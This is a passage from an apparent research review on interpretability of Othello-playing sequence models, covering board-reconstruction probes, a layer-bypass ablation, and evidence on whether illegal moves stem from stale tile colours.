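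Vafa and colleagues asked whether Othello models represent the whole board or only what they need to determine the legal moves. They fine-tuned models trained on move prediction to output the board instead. The predicted boards often contained mistakes but had the same legal moves as the true boards. They write that the model often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. The clearest results are for Mamba, which is not a transformer, so they may not carry over to Othello-GPT.

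The test with small artificial tasks included a transformer. It scored 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones, where a higher score means that the model distinguishes the boards better. But all these boards came from the first ten moves of the game, so the test doesn't cover the late boards where moves come before the full board.

### Bypassing six layers

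An experiment from the thesis that proposed the previous colour circuit shows how little the last MLP depends on most of the residual stream. Normally this MLP reads the stream after layer 6 plus the output of the last attention block. The experiment replaced the stream after layer 6 with the stream after layer 0:

$$x^{7} + \sum_h \text{Att}_7^h(x^7) \quad\longrightarrow\quad x^{1} + \sum_h \text{Att}_7^h(x^7)$$

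This removes everything that layers 1 to 6 added at the current position, except what the last attention block passes on. On 1,024 games with about 59 predictions each, illegal top choices rose from 0.007% to 0.061%, or from roughly 4 to 37. These counts are small, so the percentages are imprecise, especially the first.

The damage is easier to see in the full set of predicted moves, whose F1 score fell from 0.993 to 0.961. False alarms and misses together therefore rose from 1.4 to 8.1 per 100 correctly predicted moves. Even the intact network makes far more mistakes by this measure than when only its top choices are counted.

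The experiment doesn't show that the network can work without the board. The last attention block still reads the complete stream after layer 6, including at the current position, and about half its heads attend only to the first or last moves. The block could be copying the finished board from that stream, or the moves that layers 5 and 6 have already computed.

The result helps explain why editing colours in the last two layers has no effect. If the last MLP gets most of the information it uses through the attention block before it, a label that first becomes wrong after that block would change few moves. Wrong colours in the middle layers should be more likely to cause illegal moves, since the network uses the colours there to find the legal ones.

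### Has anyone traced an illegal move to a stale colour?

No published work has traced an illegal move to a stale tile colour, including the paper in which He and colleagues proposed the link. Doing so would require an illegal move that looks legal because one disc has the wrong colour. The disc must have had that colour earlier in the game, and correcting it must make the illegal move disappear from the network's predictions. Their smaller network would have been a good place to look, since its 99.5% accuracy implies about one mistake in every 200 predictions.

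The edits are good evidence for the last step of their hypothesis, that a wrong tile colour leads to an illegal move. But there is no evidence that this happens without an edit, or that the colour is wrong because it is stale.

An experiment by Chawla and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Their mixed network plays both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, in which the middle discs of a long line keep their old colour. They switched off a few components in layers 3 and 4 that help the network distinguish the two games. The total probability of legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but the probability of moves legal only in the other game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. In ordinary Othello, these include moves that would be legal if the middle discs hadn't flipped, which is the kind of error a stale colour would produce.

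However, these moves account for only about a third of the probability that the legal moves lost. The figures also cover both games, and in NoMidFlip the network makes the opposite mistake, treating middle discs as flipped when they aren't. Othello-GPT applies only one flipping rule, so its mistakes may have a different cause.

Rohekar and colleagues studied illegal moves that an unedited network produced. They used the last layer's attention weights to infer which earlier moves each move depends on. In one example, Black can make a move only because of a disc that Black's first move flipped, and the method correctly links the two moves. They also scored how clearly the weights separate moves that depend on each other from moves that don't.

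The average score was higher when the network's next move was legal than when it was illegal. The difference was statistically significant for games of 15 to 22 moves. Removing the highest-scoring heads also harmed legality more than removing the lowest-scoring ones. This would make sense if the network plays illegal moves when it loses track of an earlier flip. But complicated boards could both lower the score and make illegal moves more likely, and the study didn't check any tile colours.

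Cao and colleagues can use the activations after layer 5 to tell legal moves from illegal ones and to distinguish the three types of violation. They leave the causes of illegal moves to future work, so their results don't show whether a wrong tile colour was involved.

Some illegal moves are probably not caused by stale colours. In Garg's measurements, illegal predictions are about 22 times as common right after a pass as overall. In these cases the network may represent the colour of every disc correctly but be wrong about whose turn it is.
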